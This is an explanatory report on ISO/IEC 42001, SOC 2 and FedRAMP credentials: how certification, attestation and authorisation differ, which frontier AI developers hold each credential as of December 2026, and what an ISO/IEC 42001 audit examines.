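# ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP certificates held by frontier AI developers

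## What is a certificate, an attestation and an authorisation?

Under ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP, an outside party examines how a company runs its systems and reports its findings in writing. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing the development and use of AI. SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a type of report in which accountants assess a company's security and related safeguards. FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program) vets cloud services for the US government. Frontier AI developers, which build some of the most capable AI models, show customers credentials from these schemes. Only the ISO standard is specific to AI. SOC 2 and FedRAMP both date from 2011, years before companies began selling access to large language models.

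A hospital administrator choosing an AI chatbot may read on the vendor's website that the company is "certified". The administrator needs to know who made that judgement, what it covers and what evidence supports it, but can't tell from the word alone. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, for example, groups a SOC 2 report, several ISO certificates and a badge marked as a self-assessment under the heading "Our accreditations". Strictly speaking, none of these is an accreditation. Accountants write SOC 2 reports, certification bodies issue ISO certificates, and in a self-assessment the company answers the questions itself.

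Much of the examiner's work for any of these credentials concerns controls. A control is a specific measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a rule that two people must approve any change to a live system. In its glossary, FedRAMP (2026) includes policies, procedures and activities as well as technical mechanisms among the security measures it expects, so both encryption and a yearly training session can be controls.

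### Certification: the ISO certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as a written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The *Certification* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "third party" for such a body, meaning one that is neither the seller nor the buyer. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, which means the policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to run an activity such as AI development.

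ISO publishes the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. An "ISO certified" company has been audited by a commercial certification body, not by ISO. The company chooses and pays that body and opens its records to the body's auditors, who compare what they find with the standard.

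Accreditation is formal recognition by another independent body that a certification body is competent and follows the international standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1. For example, Anthropic (2025) announced that it held a certificate from Schellman Compliance, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited. DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* explains that accreditors typically audit certifiers every year and can withdraw their accreditation.

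The weak point in this chain is that certification bodies can choose whether to seek accreditation, as ISO confirms in its advice to would-be certifiers. ISO also cautions that an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable, but a buyer shown an unaccredited certificate has only the certifier's word that it is competent. Anyone can look up accredited certificates in IAF CertSearch, a public database.

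An ISO management-system certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each year between full audits. The public can usually read the certificate, which is a page or two listing the standard, the holder and the activities it covers. The company normally keeps the auditors' report private.

### Attestation: the SOC 2 report

An attestation is an accountant's formal opinion on whether a company's claims about its own controls are fairly stated. The company's management first describes the system and asserts that its controls meet certain criteria. An independent firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) then tests that assertion and signs an opinion on it. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's US body. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), a guide by a practising auditor, says they always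 cover security and, if the company chooses, can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity.

A SOC 2 examination does not produce a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* entry points out in contrasting it with ISO's security standard. A company that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" is therefore using the wrong word. The difference matters because a company either has a certificate or doesn't, while an accountant can sign an opinion that records exceptions or concludes that some controls did not meet the criteria. If a company has a SOC 2 report, the hospital administrator knows that an examination took place, but has to read the report to learn how it went.

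The company under examination hires and pays the accountant, who is subject to the same checks as the rest of the profession. State boards license CPAs, and other accountants review a firm's finished work in a process called peer review. A notice on AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page shows where these checks can be weak. The institute is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor that sells SOC compliance services. The measures it describes mostly apply after the event. It warns that it will act against members found to have broken professional standards or stayed outside peer review, and it helps state regulators deal with people who have no licence.

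A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but it becomes outdated. A Type 1 report assesses the design of controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a past period, often several months to a year. Neither covers the day the buyer reads it. As one benchmark, the US government's FedRAMP (2026) accepts a Type 2 report towards its lowest class of authorisation only if the company completed the process within the past 12 months. Where one applies, it also asks for a "bridge or gap letter", which is the company's own unaudited statement about the time since the audit period ended.

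According to CPA Practice Advisor (2017), a company can share its report with customers, regulators, suppliers and directors, but the accounting profession restricts wider use. In practice, the public sees only a badge, while serious buyers get the report by signing a confidentiality agreement.

### Authorisation: FedRAMP

An authorisation is a government decision about whether its agencies may rely on a service. The American system has two such decisions with nearly the same name. In the first, FedRAMP confirms that a cloud service has completed FedRAMP's assessment process. Memorandum M-24-15 from the White House budget office describes this as a finding that the service's security is "presumptively adequate" for federal use, and adds that it is not an endorsement. Each agency that wants the service then makes the second decision, the "authorization to operate", in which a senior official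 accepts the risk of running the service with that agency's data.

The shared word "authorisation" misled people. In a proposal of January 2026, FedRAMP reported that cloud providers often mistook a FedRAMP authorisation for a government-wide permit. Federal employees thought they could use any authorised service without asking their own agency, and some security officials adopted services without reading the file. FedRAMP has since changed the official term to "FedRAMP Certification", under rules that it launched in June 2026 and that bind everyone from 1 January 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). The old Low, Moderate and High levels became Classes B, C and D, and a new Class A was added below them for providers working towards a higher one, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). US law still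 uses "authorization", which at least distinguishes the government's step from an ISO certificate.

It is not entirely clear how much assurance a FedRAMP authorisation gives. Under the memorandum, agencies must presume that the assessment is adequate for use at or below the level at which FedRAMP authorised the service, unless they can show a need for more or a serious gap in the file. Yet FedRAMP (2026) said in a February notice that its decision does not guarantee a service's fitness for a given level, and that the class reflects the depth of the information supplied, "not the overall security of a system". The two statements are compatible if the presumption applies only to the assessment, not to the service. On that reading, an agency need not repeat the assessment, but it still has to read the results and decide for itself. Draft rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in May would likewise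 require an agency to complete its own authorisation before it uses a service inside a federal system.

The FedRAMP Board, which represents federal agencies, sets the requirements in line with NIST's standards. For Classes B to D, the provider pays a private, independent assessor to examine the service, and FedRAMP makes the final assessment. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed collecting data on the cost of these assessments. It dropped the proposal after receiving 48 comments, most of them about the burden and the intrusion into business information.

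In all three schemes, the company being examined pays its examiner, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. FedRAMP addresses this with detailed recognition rules for assessors (FedRAMP, 2026). Each assessor needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, which checks it every year and reassesses it in full at least every two years. An assessor that has advised on a service must normally wait two years before assessing it, and one that has lost recognition twice can never regain it. The same firm may well work under all three schemes. Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together* describes the company as a CPA firm, an ISO certification body and a FedRAMP assessor.

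A FedRAMP authorisation lasts as long as the provider meets its continuing duties, which include a yearly independent assessment and quarterly reports. It can lapse for mundane reasons. In July 2026 FedRAMP sent a test message to the security inbox of every service it lists. Providers of 652 services replied. FedRAMP publicly named the ten services whose providers did not, and gave those providers about two weeks to produce a plan or lose their status.

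Anyone can look up a service in FedRAMP's online Marketplace, and new rules require providers to publish basic information about each service. The detailed evidence goes to the agencies. It usually remains the provider's intellectual property, according to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026).

### Auditing a process, testing a product, evaluating a model

A laboratory tests a kettle by plugging it in and measuring what happens. An auditor of the kettle factory's management system may never test a kettle, but asks whether the factory has a procedure for testing them, whether staff follow it, and what they do with the ones that fail. ISO makes a similar distinction when it defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object, usually in a laboratory, and gives a blood test as an example.

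Evaluating an AI model is like the kettle test. Researchers give the model tasks or hostile prompts and record, for example, whether it can find a way into a protected network or whether it refuses to help with a poison. An auditor of the company's processes might confirm that staff ran these evaluations on schedule and that a named manager signed off the results. The auditor can do this without judging whether the model is dangerous.

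FedRAMP tells its assessors to inspect the running service to check whether the provider built what it documented (verification) and whether what it built produces the intended result (validation). The intended result is a secure cloud service, so a service could pass even if its model gives dangerous advice to a properly logged-in user over an encrypted connection.

### Reasonable assurance

Accountants say that an examination such as SOC 2 gives "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. Certainty is impossible partly because people can forge records or collude to hide a failure, and partly because checking everything is impractical. ISO auditors do not generally use that term, but they also work from samples. FedRAMP prefers complete automated data where it exists and allows representative sampling where a full review would add little or is impossible.

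Sampling detects frequent failures more reliably than occasional ones. Suppose a company requires a second engineer to approve every software change and makes 5,000 changes a year. An auditor picks 25 of them at random and finds an approval for each. If engineers skipped the approval one time in ten, a sample would be clean only about 7% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 25 times), so the auditor can be fairly sure that the rate of skipped approvals is lower than that. If they skipped it one time in a hundred, the sample would still be clean about 78% of the time. That is good enough for many purposes, although an intruder may be able to exploit a single lapse.

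### Two terms from AI safety

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, for example through help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. Security audits mainly aim to prevent events like the theft of a customer database, which are serious but much smaller in scale.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards each capability requires. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which its announcement listed as earlier work that the ISO certificate builds on. Developers write their own safety frameworks, but other organisations write the criteria for ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP.

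### The three credentials compared

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | FedRAMP authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Certification | Attestation | Authorisation (official name since June 2026: FedRAMP Certification) |
| Who sets the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | FedRAMP, in line with NIST standards |
| Who does the work | A certification body | An independent CPA firm | Usually an independent assessor, then FedRAMP |
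| Who pays | The company | The company | The cloud provider |
| Who checks the checker | An accreditation body, if the certifier opts for one | State licensing boards, peer reviewers and AICPA | The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, and FedRAMP |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with yearly audits | No expiry date, but it covers only a past date or period | As long as the provider meets its continuing duties |
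| What the public may read | The certificate | Usually no more than a badge or summary | The Marketplace entry and basic service information |

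## Which certificates do frontier AI developers hold?

As of the start of December 2026, six large AI developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or say they do: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. There is no public sign that Meta, Mistral or xAI has one, although Mistral and xAI report security audits. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own websites, and it is uneven. Every ISO certificate has a scope, which defines the products and activities that the auditor examined. Some companies publish a sentence on scope, while others only name a product or two.

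### Who has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and since when

The earliest of the six certificates went to Alibaba's cloud business. China Quality Certification Centre issued it on 28 August 2024, eight months after ISO and IEC published the standard, according to the centre's notice, *CQC Issued the First Artificial Intelligence Management System Certificate to Alibaba Cloud* (2024). Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, followed in November. Patil writes in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate. Alibaba's certificate is older, so this is true only if Alibaba's cloud business is not a major provider or its certificate was not accredited. The centre's notice does not mention accreditation.

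Google Cloud announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 18 December 2024 (Manfra, 2024), and Anthropic announced its own on 13 January 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI give no date for theirs. Microsoft must have had at least one by 20 November 2025, because Om_Vaiti (2025) reported that day that it had earned CSA STAR for AI 42001, a credential that builds on the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

When a developer's certifier is publicly known, it is often Schellman Compliance, which certified Anthropic and, according to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, AWS. Microsoft got its Azure certificate from Mastermind, a firm accredited by the International Accreditation Service. Google does not name its certifier on its compliance page, but tells readers to look up the certificate in the IAF CertSearch database.

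AWS says its auditors carried out the first yearly surveillance audit in November 2025 and recorded no findings, meaning they reported no failures to meet the standard.

### What each certificate covers

OpenAI makes the widest claim. Its *Security & privacy* page describes an AI management system that covers consumer and business "products and models", in the company's role as an AI producer and an AI provider. In ISO's vocabulary, a producer designs and develops AI systems and a provider offers them to customers. Taken literally, the statement covers building models as well as running ChatGPT.

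The scope of Anthropic's certificate is less clear. Its announcement refers to "our AI management system" and to how the company designs, develops and deploys AI, without naming a product. Its help site lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, which programmers use to access its models, and directs users of the Free, Pro and Max plans to a different article. The certificate may cover only the commercial products, or it may cover the whole company and the help article may have been written for business buyers.

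The certificate's scope wording would settle this, but Anthropic does not quote it in either place. Anthropic keeps the certificate in its online Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also lists Anthropic in a public register. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms an ISO/IEC 42001 credential created or renewed on 21 October 2025, but does not give the scope or issuer.

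The missing wording matters because Anthropic describes such certifications as independent validation of its risk frameworks, and an outsider cannot tell from this description which frameworks the auditor examined. In the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists the certificate, along with red teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) and threat modelling, as one of the ways it assesses "catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks".

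The cloud companies describe their scopes more specifically, and those scopes are narrower. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, a consumer chatbot. It does not mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. AWS's original certificate covered four services. Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to AI models, and Amazon Q Business is a workplace assistant. The other two, Textract and Transcribe, are not frontier AI services. They extract text from documents and convert speech to text.

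Microsoft has two separate scopes. Mastermind audited the one that covers Azure AI Foundry Models, a catalogue of models that customers can build on, and Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. The catalogue includes OpenAI's models, hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes the other scope, which covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistants that work alongside Word, Excel and Outlook.

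Suppose the hospital administrator from the previous section buys Microsoft 365 Copilot for the office staff, while the hospital's programmers build a triage tool on an Azure model. The claim "Microsoft is ISO 42001 certified" is true for both Copilot and the Azure model, but the administrator needs a separate certificate for each to support it. Neither certificate covers the triage tool. AWS likewise tells its customers that building on a certified service does not make them certified.

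A certificate's scope can also centre on a model family. IBM, which is not usually counted as a frontier developer, announced a certificate from Schellman for its Granite models. Naming the models describes the scope more clearly than "AI management system" does.

### Where a company's own pages don't match

OpenAI publishes little to support its broad claim. It writes that it "maintains" certifications for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. For ISO/IEC 42001, it writes only that it maintains a management system, which a company can do without an auditor. But a badge on the same page reads "ISO 42001 Certified", so OpenAI is evidently claiming a certificate, though it does not name the certification body or give a date.

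OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated on 28 July, shows which of eight business products fall under SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a privacy standard, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers download audit documents, lists four ISO standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's register has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry for Anthropic, but the alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) shows only a self-assessment.

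None of this is strong evidence that the certificate doesn't exist. OpenAI's table is organised by product, and a certificate for a company-wide system may not fit into it. Google Cloud's list of services, updated on 16 July 2026, similarly covers ISO 27001 and SOC reports but omits ISO/IEC 42001, although Google claims to hold that certificate. OpenAI's register entry was last updated in June 2025, so the company may have obtained the certificate later.

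Two outside sources also suggest that OpenAI has a certificate. The *OpenAI* entry on stackposture, an anonymous website that tracks vendors' credentials, records that the trust portal did list ISO/IEC 42001 on 10 June 2026. CEPA, a policy institute, includes OpenAI in its list of certified companies. Neither source names an issuer, and both may be relying on OpenAI's statements. Most likely, OpenAI has a certificate and its web pages are inconsistent. Until the issuer is public, outsiders cannot check whether it was accredited.

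The mismatch over ISO 27001 is smaller. OpenAI's security page lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu as in scope. The July table also shows full coverage for ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and the Codex coding assistant, probably because it is newer. Neither list includes ordinary consumer ChatGPT, so the ISO/IEC 42001 statement is the only one of OpenAI's ISO and SOC claims that covers free accounts.

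Alibaba's certifier announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued to the company in August 2024. The *Trust Center*, the compliance page of the Qwen Cloud service that sells Alibaba's Qwen models, lists credentials for information security, business continuity, quality and service management, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate would normally run until August 2027, so ordinary expiry does not explain the omission. Qwen Cloud may fall outside the certificate's scope, which the certifier's notice does not include.

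### Security certificates and SOC 2 reports

The older security credentials are more common, and smaller developers tend to get them first. Anthropic lists ISO 27001 and both types of SOC 2 report for its commercial products. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) was issued under the state's scheme for vetting cloud services and runs from 9 April 2026 to 8 April 2029. Its product description places Claude for Enterprise and the API in a production environment that a SOC 2 Type 2 examination has assessed.

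OpenAI is unusually open about the periods its SOC 2 reports cover. Its latest Type 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and the previous one covered the first half of 2025, with no gap between them. Customers with an account can read the reports, and the company's ISO 27001 certificate is public. OpenAI lists FedRAMP authorisation at the Low and Moderate levels for its government products.

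Google Cloud reports ISO 27001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 for the Gemini products in its cloud. Alibaba's ISO 27001 certificate is easier to check than most because the certifier, BSI (the British Standards Institution's certification business), lists each service in scope in a public directory. The list includes Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for building on AI models. The certificate is valid until 3 November 2027. Qwen Cloud also displays a SOC 2 report for its generative-AI platform, separate from its general SOC 2 report.

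### Developers with no known ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

xAI's *Security* page, updated in May 2026, describes the company as "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and refers customers to its Trust Center for anything more, provided that they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. It would be easy to come away thinking that xAI also has the AI certificate. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), its safety framework, cites ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the standards that the company refers to, but any company can refer to a standard without an audit. The entry for its Grok chatbot in Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) is a questionnaire about security controls, not an ISO certificate. A certificate could still exist behind the non-disclosure agreement.

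The French developer Mistral reports SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701. Its short help article, *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification*, does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, which is unsurprising because the question in the title is only about SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

The only relevant certificate found for Meta is an ISO 27001 certificate for Horizon managed services, a product for businesses that use its headsets, which is unrelated to its AI models. Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* include a promise not to train AI models on customers' content, but this is the company's own commitment, not an auditor's finding. No ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was found for the Llama API or the Meta AI assistant, and it is unknown whether Meta's other models are covered by one.

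The same is true of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. This is weak evidence, because a Chinese certificate might appear only in a Chinese-language notice or database. Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent have not been checked.

### The register in December 2026

"Not public" means that the information is not in the company's main compliance pages or announcements, though it may still be on the certificate or in the report. For Microsoft and Amazon, the table lists only ISO/IEC 42001, although both have other security credentials.

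| Developer | Credential | Products or activities in scope | Issuer | Date | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | "AI management system"; listed for commercial products | Schellman Compliance | Announced 13 January 2025 | Announcement and register entry; certificate is in the Trust Center |
| Anthropic | ISO 27001; SOC 2 Types 1 and 2 | Commercial products | Not public | Not public | A list; copies on request |
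| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business products and models, as producer and provider | Not public | Not public | One sentence and a badge |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001 and 27701 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and other business products | Not public | Product table of 28 July 2026 | Product table; ISO 27001 certificate |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | API and ChatGPT business products | Not public | Period ending 30 June 2026 | Product table; report for customers with an account |
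| OpenAI | FedRAMP Low and Moderate | Government versions of ChatGPT and the API | FedRAMP | Product table of 28 July 2026 | Product table |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace, Gemini app | Not on its compliance page | Announced 18 December 2024 | Certificate, through IAF CertSearch |
| Google | ISO 27001; SOC 2 | Listed cloud services, including Gemini products | Not public | Service list of 16 July 2026 | Service list |
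| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot | Mastermind | Not public | Announcement; certificate and report through the Service Trust Portal |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Not on its overview page | Not public | Overview; certificate and audit report through the Service Trust Portal |
| Amazon | ISO/IEC 42001 | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract, Transcribe | Schellman Compliance | November 2024; surveillance audit November 2025 | Announcements; certificate through the AWS console |
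| Meta | ISO 27001 | Horizon managed services, not AI models | Not public | Not public | A statement |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | Not public | Not public | Claimed on a page of 9 May 2026 | A statement; details under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Mistral | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO 27001 and 27701 | Not public | Not public | Not public | A statement; reports on request |
| Alibaba | ISO/IEC 42001 | Alibaba Cloud; products not public | China Quality Certification Centre | 28 August 2024 | Certifier's notice |
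| Alibaba | ISO 27001 | Many cloud services, including Model Studio | BSI | Valid to 3 November 2027 | Full scope in the certifier's directory |
| Alibaba (Qwen Cloud) | SOC 2 Type 2; generative-AI SOC 2 | Qwen Cloud; generative-AI platform | Not public | Not public | Badges; reports on request |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zhipu | No ISO/IEC 42001 certificate found | – | – | – | – |

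## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examine?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company makes decisions about its AI systems and whether its staff follow its written procedures. The company sets its own limits on how capable or risky a model may be, since the standard contains none. The auditor checks that the company has set these limits and kept to them.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and a certified organisation must meet all of them. It also selects from 38 controls in Annex A. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), reproduces the ISO text unchanged. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice, and some of the strongest-sounding passages in the standard are advice.

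### Context and leadership: clauses 4 and 5

Under clause 4, the organisation must work out what its AI systems are for, what its role is (producer, provider or customer, for example), which laws apply, whether climate change is a relevant issue and what other people expect of it. It must also choose which of those expectations its management system will address, then define the scope of that system in writing.

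If the scope covers only part of a larger company, notes in the standard's definitions limit "organization" to that part and "top management" to the people who run it. For Microsoft's Copilot certificate, the leaders with duties under the standard may therefore be the heads of the Copilot business rather than the company's chief executive.

Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and give someone the authority to report on how the management system performs. The policy must include commitments to meet "applicable requirements", such as laws and contracts, and to keep improving the management system.

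### Planning: clause 6

Most of the substantive requirements are in clause 6. The organisation first establishes AI risk criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then defines an AI risk assessment procedure in which staff identify risks, estimate their consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate their likelihood where they can, and compare the results with the criteria. The procedure must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated.

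In the next step, risk treatment, the organisation decides what to do about each risk and which controls it needs, then compares these controls with Annex A in case it has missed any. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

A separate AI system impact assessment covers how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. If fraudsters are likely to use a chatbot to write convincing emails, for example, its developer has to assess the harm that could do. The developer then uses the impact assessment's results in its risk assessment. The accompanying guidance suggests areas to consider, including health, human rights, access to loans and interference in elections.

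The organisation records its choice of controls in a statement of applicability and must justify including or excluding each one. It may exclude a control for one AI system while keeping it for others. It can justify an exclusion on the grounds that its own risk assessment did not show a need for the control.

### Running and checking the system: clauses 7 to 10

Clause 7 covers support. Staff whose work affects AI performance must be competent, and the organisation must have evidence of this, such as training records. Everyone working under its control must know about the AI policy. Clause 8 covers operation, where the organisation carries out its plans. It must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change. It must also control the outside products and services that the management system relies on.

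Clause 9 requires the organisation to monitor its performance, run internal audits and have top management review the results. When something goes wrong, clause 10 requires it to find the cause, look for similar failures and check whether the fix worked.

Much of the audit covers requirements common to ISO's management-system standards, which share clause numbers and a good deal of wording. A developer that already has an ISO 27001 security certificate can therefore reuse its procedures for document control, internal audit and management review. The parts specific to AI are mainly the risk and impact assessments and Annex A.

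### The 38 controls in Annex A

The controls fall under nine headings, numbered A.2 to A.10.

| Heading | Number of controls | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing the AI policy, fitting it to other policies, reviewing it |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way for staff to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and people |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assessing and documenting effects on people and societies |
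| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring and logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, origin and preparation |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | User information, reports of harm, news of incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Responsible use and intended use |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Suppliers, customers and who is responsible for what |

Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. The guidance in Annex B recommends that employees and contractors be able to report anonymously or in confidence, that qualified staff have the power to investigate, and that nobody suffer reprisals. An organisation must consider this guidance, but it doesn't have to explain departures from it in the statement of applicability. A developer could therefore adopt the control with a much weaker reporting channel than the one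 Annex B describes.

A.6.2.4 covers testing. The organisation has to define and document its "verification and validation measures" and specify criteria for using them. According to the guidance, these might include test methods, test data and acceptable error rates. One developer might require a model to refuse 99% of a set of hostile prompts, while another might require only 90% or not use hostile prompts at all.

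A.6.2.5 covers deployment. The organisation documents a plan and makes sure that "appropriate requirements" are met before release. It again writes the requirements itself, and they could include passing certain tests or getting a manager's signature.

A.6.2.8 is more definite. The organisation decides at which stages to keep event logs, but it must keep them at least while the system is in use. An auditor can check this by choosing a date and asking for that day's logs.

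### How the audit runs

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers, and the newer ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. NABCB, which accredits certification bodies in India, reproduces most of both standards in a checklist for its assessors, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

Before the audit, the certifier asks the company whether it will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it decides it can't, the audit can't go ahead until the two sides arrange access. This matters for a frontier developer, which may be reluctant to show outsiders its training data or its most sensitive test results.

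The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021) says the auditor also evaluates whether the company is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews. The certifier LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes an initial visit, usually two days long, in which the auditor holds a review with top management and examines the AI systems' life cycle and impact. The company then has time to deal with any problems before stage 2.

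Stage 2 is the main on-site examination, although auditors can do some of the work remotely. They interview staff, watch processes and read records, working from samples. At an AI developer, an auditor might pick four model releases from the past year and ask for the risk assessment, test results and approval for each. The auditor might then ask an engineer who worked on one of them to describe what happened, and compare the answer with the records.

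The company agrees the dates of these visits in advance, normally provides a guide to accompany each auditor, and can object to a particular auditor if it has a valid reason. It can tidy up and rehearse interviews before a visit, but inventing a year of consistent records is harder.

When an auditor finds that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, according to the ISO definition quoted in *Major nonconformity* by the EU's railway agency (ERA). Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can add up to a major one. If one of ten sampled impact assessments lacked a signature, the nonconformity would probably be minor. If seven did, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the approval process doesn't work.

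The auditor mustn't suggest the cause of a nonconformity or a solution, since that would be consulting. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the certification decision. If there is a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify the correction before certifying the company, and if it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to accept the company's plan to correct it. A newly certified company may therefore still have known minor nonconformities that it has promised to fix.

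The certificate must give the scope, the dates and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a developer can't properly use it to call a model "ISO 42001 certified".

### Surveillance and renewal

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and at least one is required in every calendar year without a recertification audit. Auditors always examine internal audits, management review, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. They don't have to examine the full system, so the clean result that Patil reported for AWS may not cover all of it.

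In the third year, before the certificate expires, the certifier carries out a recertification audit of the whole system. Between visits, the company must promptly tell the certifier about important changes, such as new owners, the departure of key managers or a major change to the management system. The certifier can make short-notice or unannounced visits to investigate complaints or follow up on changes. It must suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses audits. NABCB says a suspension would usually last no more than six months. If the company still hasn't solved the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

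A developer doesn't need the auditor's permission to release a model, and it may release several between annual visits. Clause 8 requires the developer to assess the risks when it proposes a significant change, but an auditor would normally find out months later whether it had done so, and only if the audit sample included that release.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the certification market being new. By July 2025, Alibaba, AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic had already announced certificates. Their certifiers had the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and could have consulted drafts of the new standard, but the AI-specific rules were not yet final.

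Under those rules, each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training and at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one of them related to AI systems. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of relevant training and have recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, every control in Annex A and the risks of the client's line of business. If there are signs of an incident that seriously harmed people, the team must be able to trace them to the responsible part of the management system.

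One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement for someone auditing a frontier AI developer. The certifier must define the knowledge each audit requires and can add a technical expert to the team, but no rule requires experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities. Team leaders would normally need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but during a transition period that runs into 2027 they can count ISO 27001 security audits instead.

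To stay independent, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits. It also may not outsource the certification audit to another organisation.

ISO/IEC 42006 also governs how long an audit takes. The contents list of the final draft by ISO (2025) shows that the calculation starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, and that the certifier then adjusts the result. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a page by an audit firm, gives figures that it attributes to the standard. These are some of them, in auditor days:

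| People involved with AI | AI producer | Organisation with several roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 17.5 |

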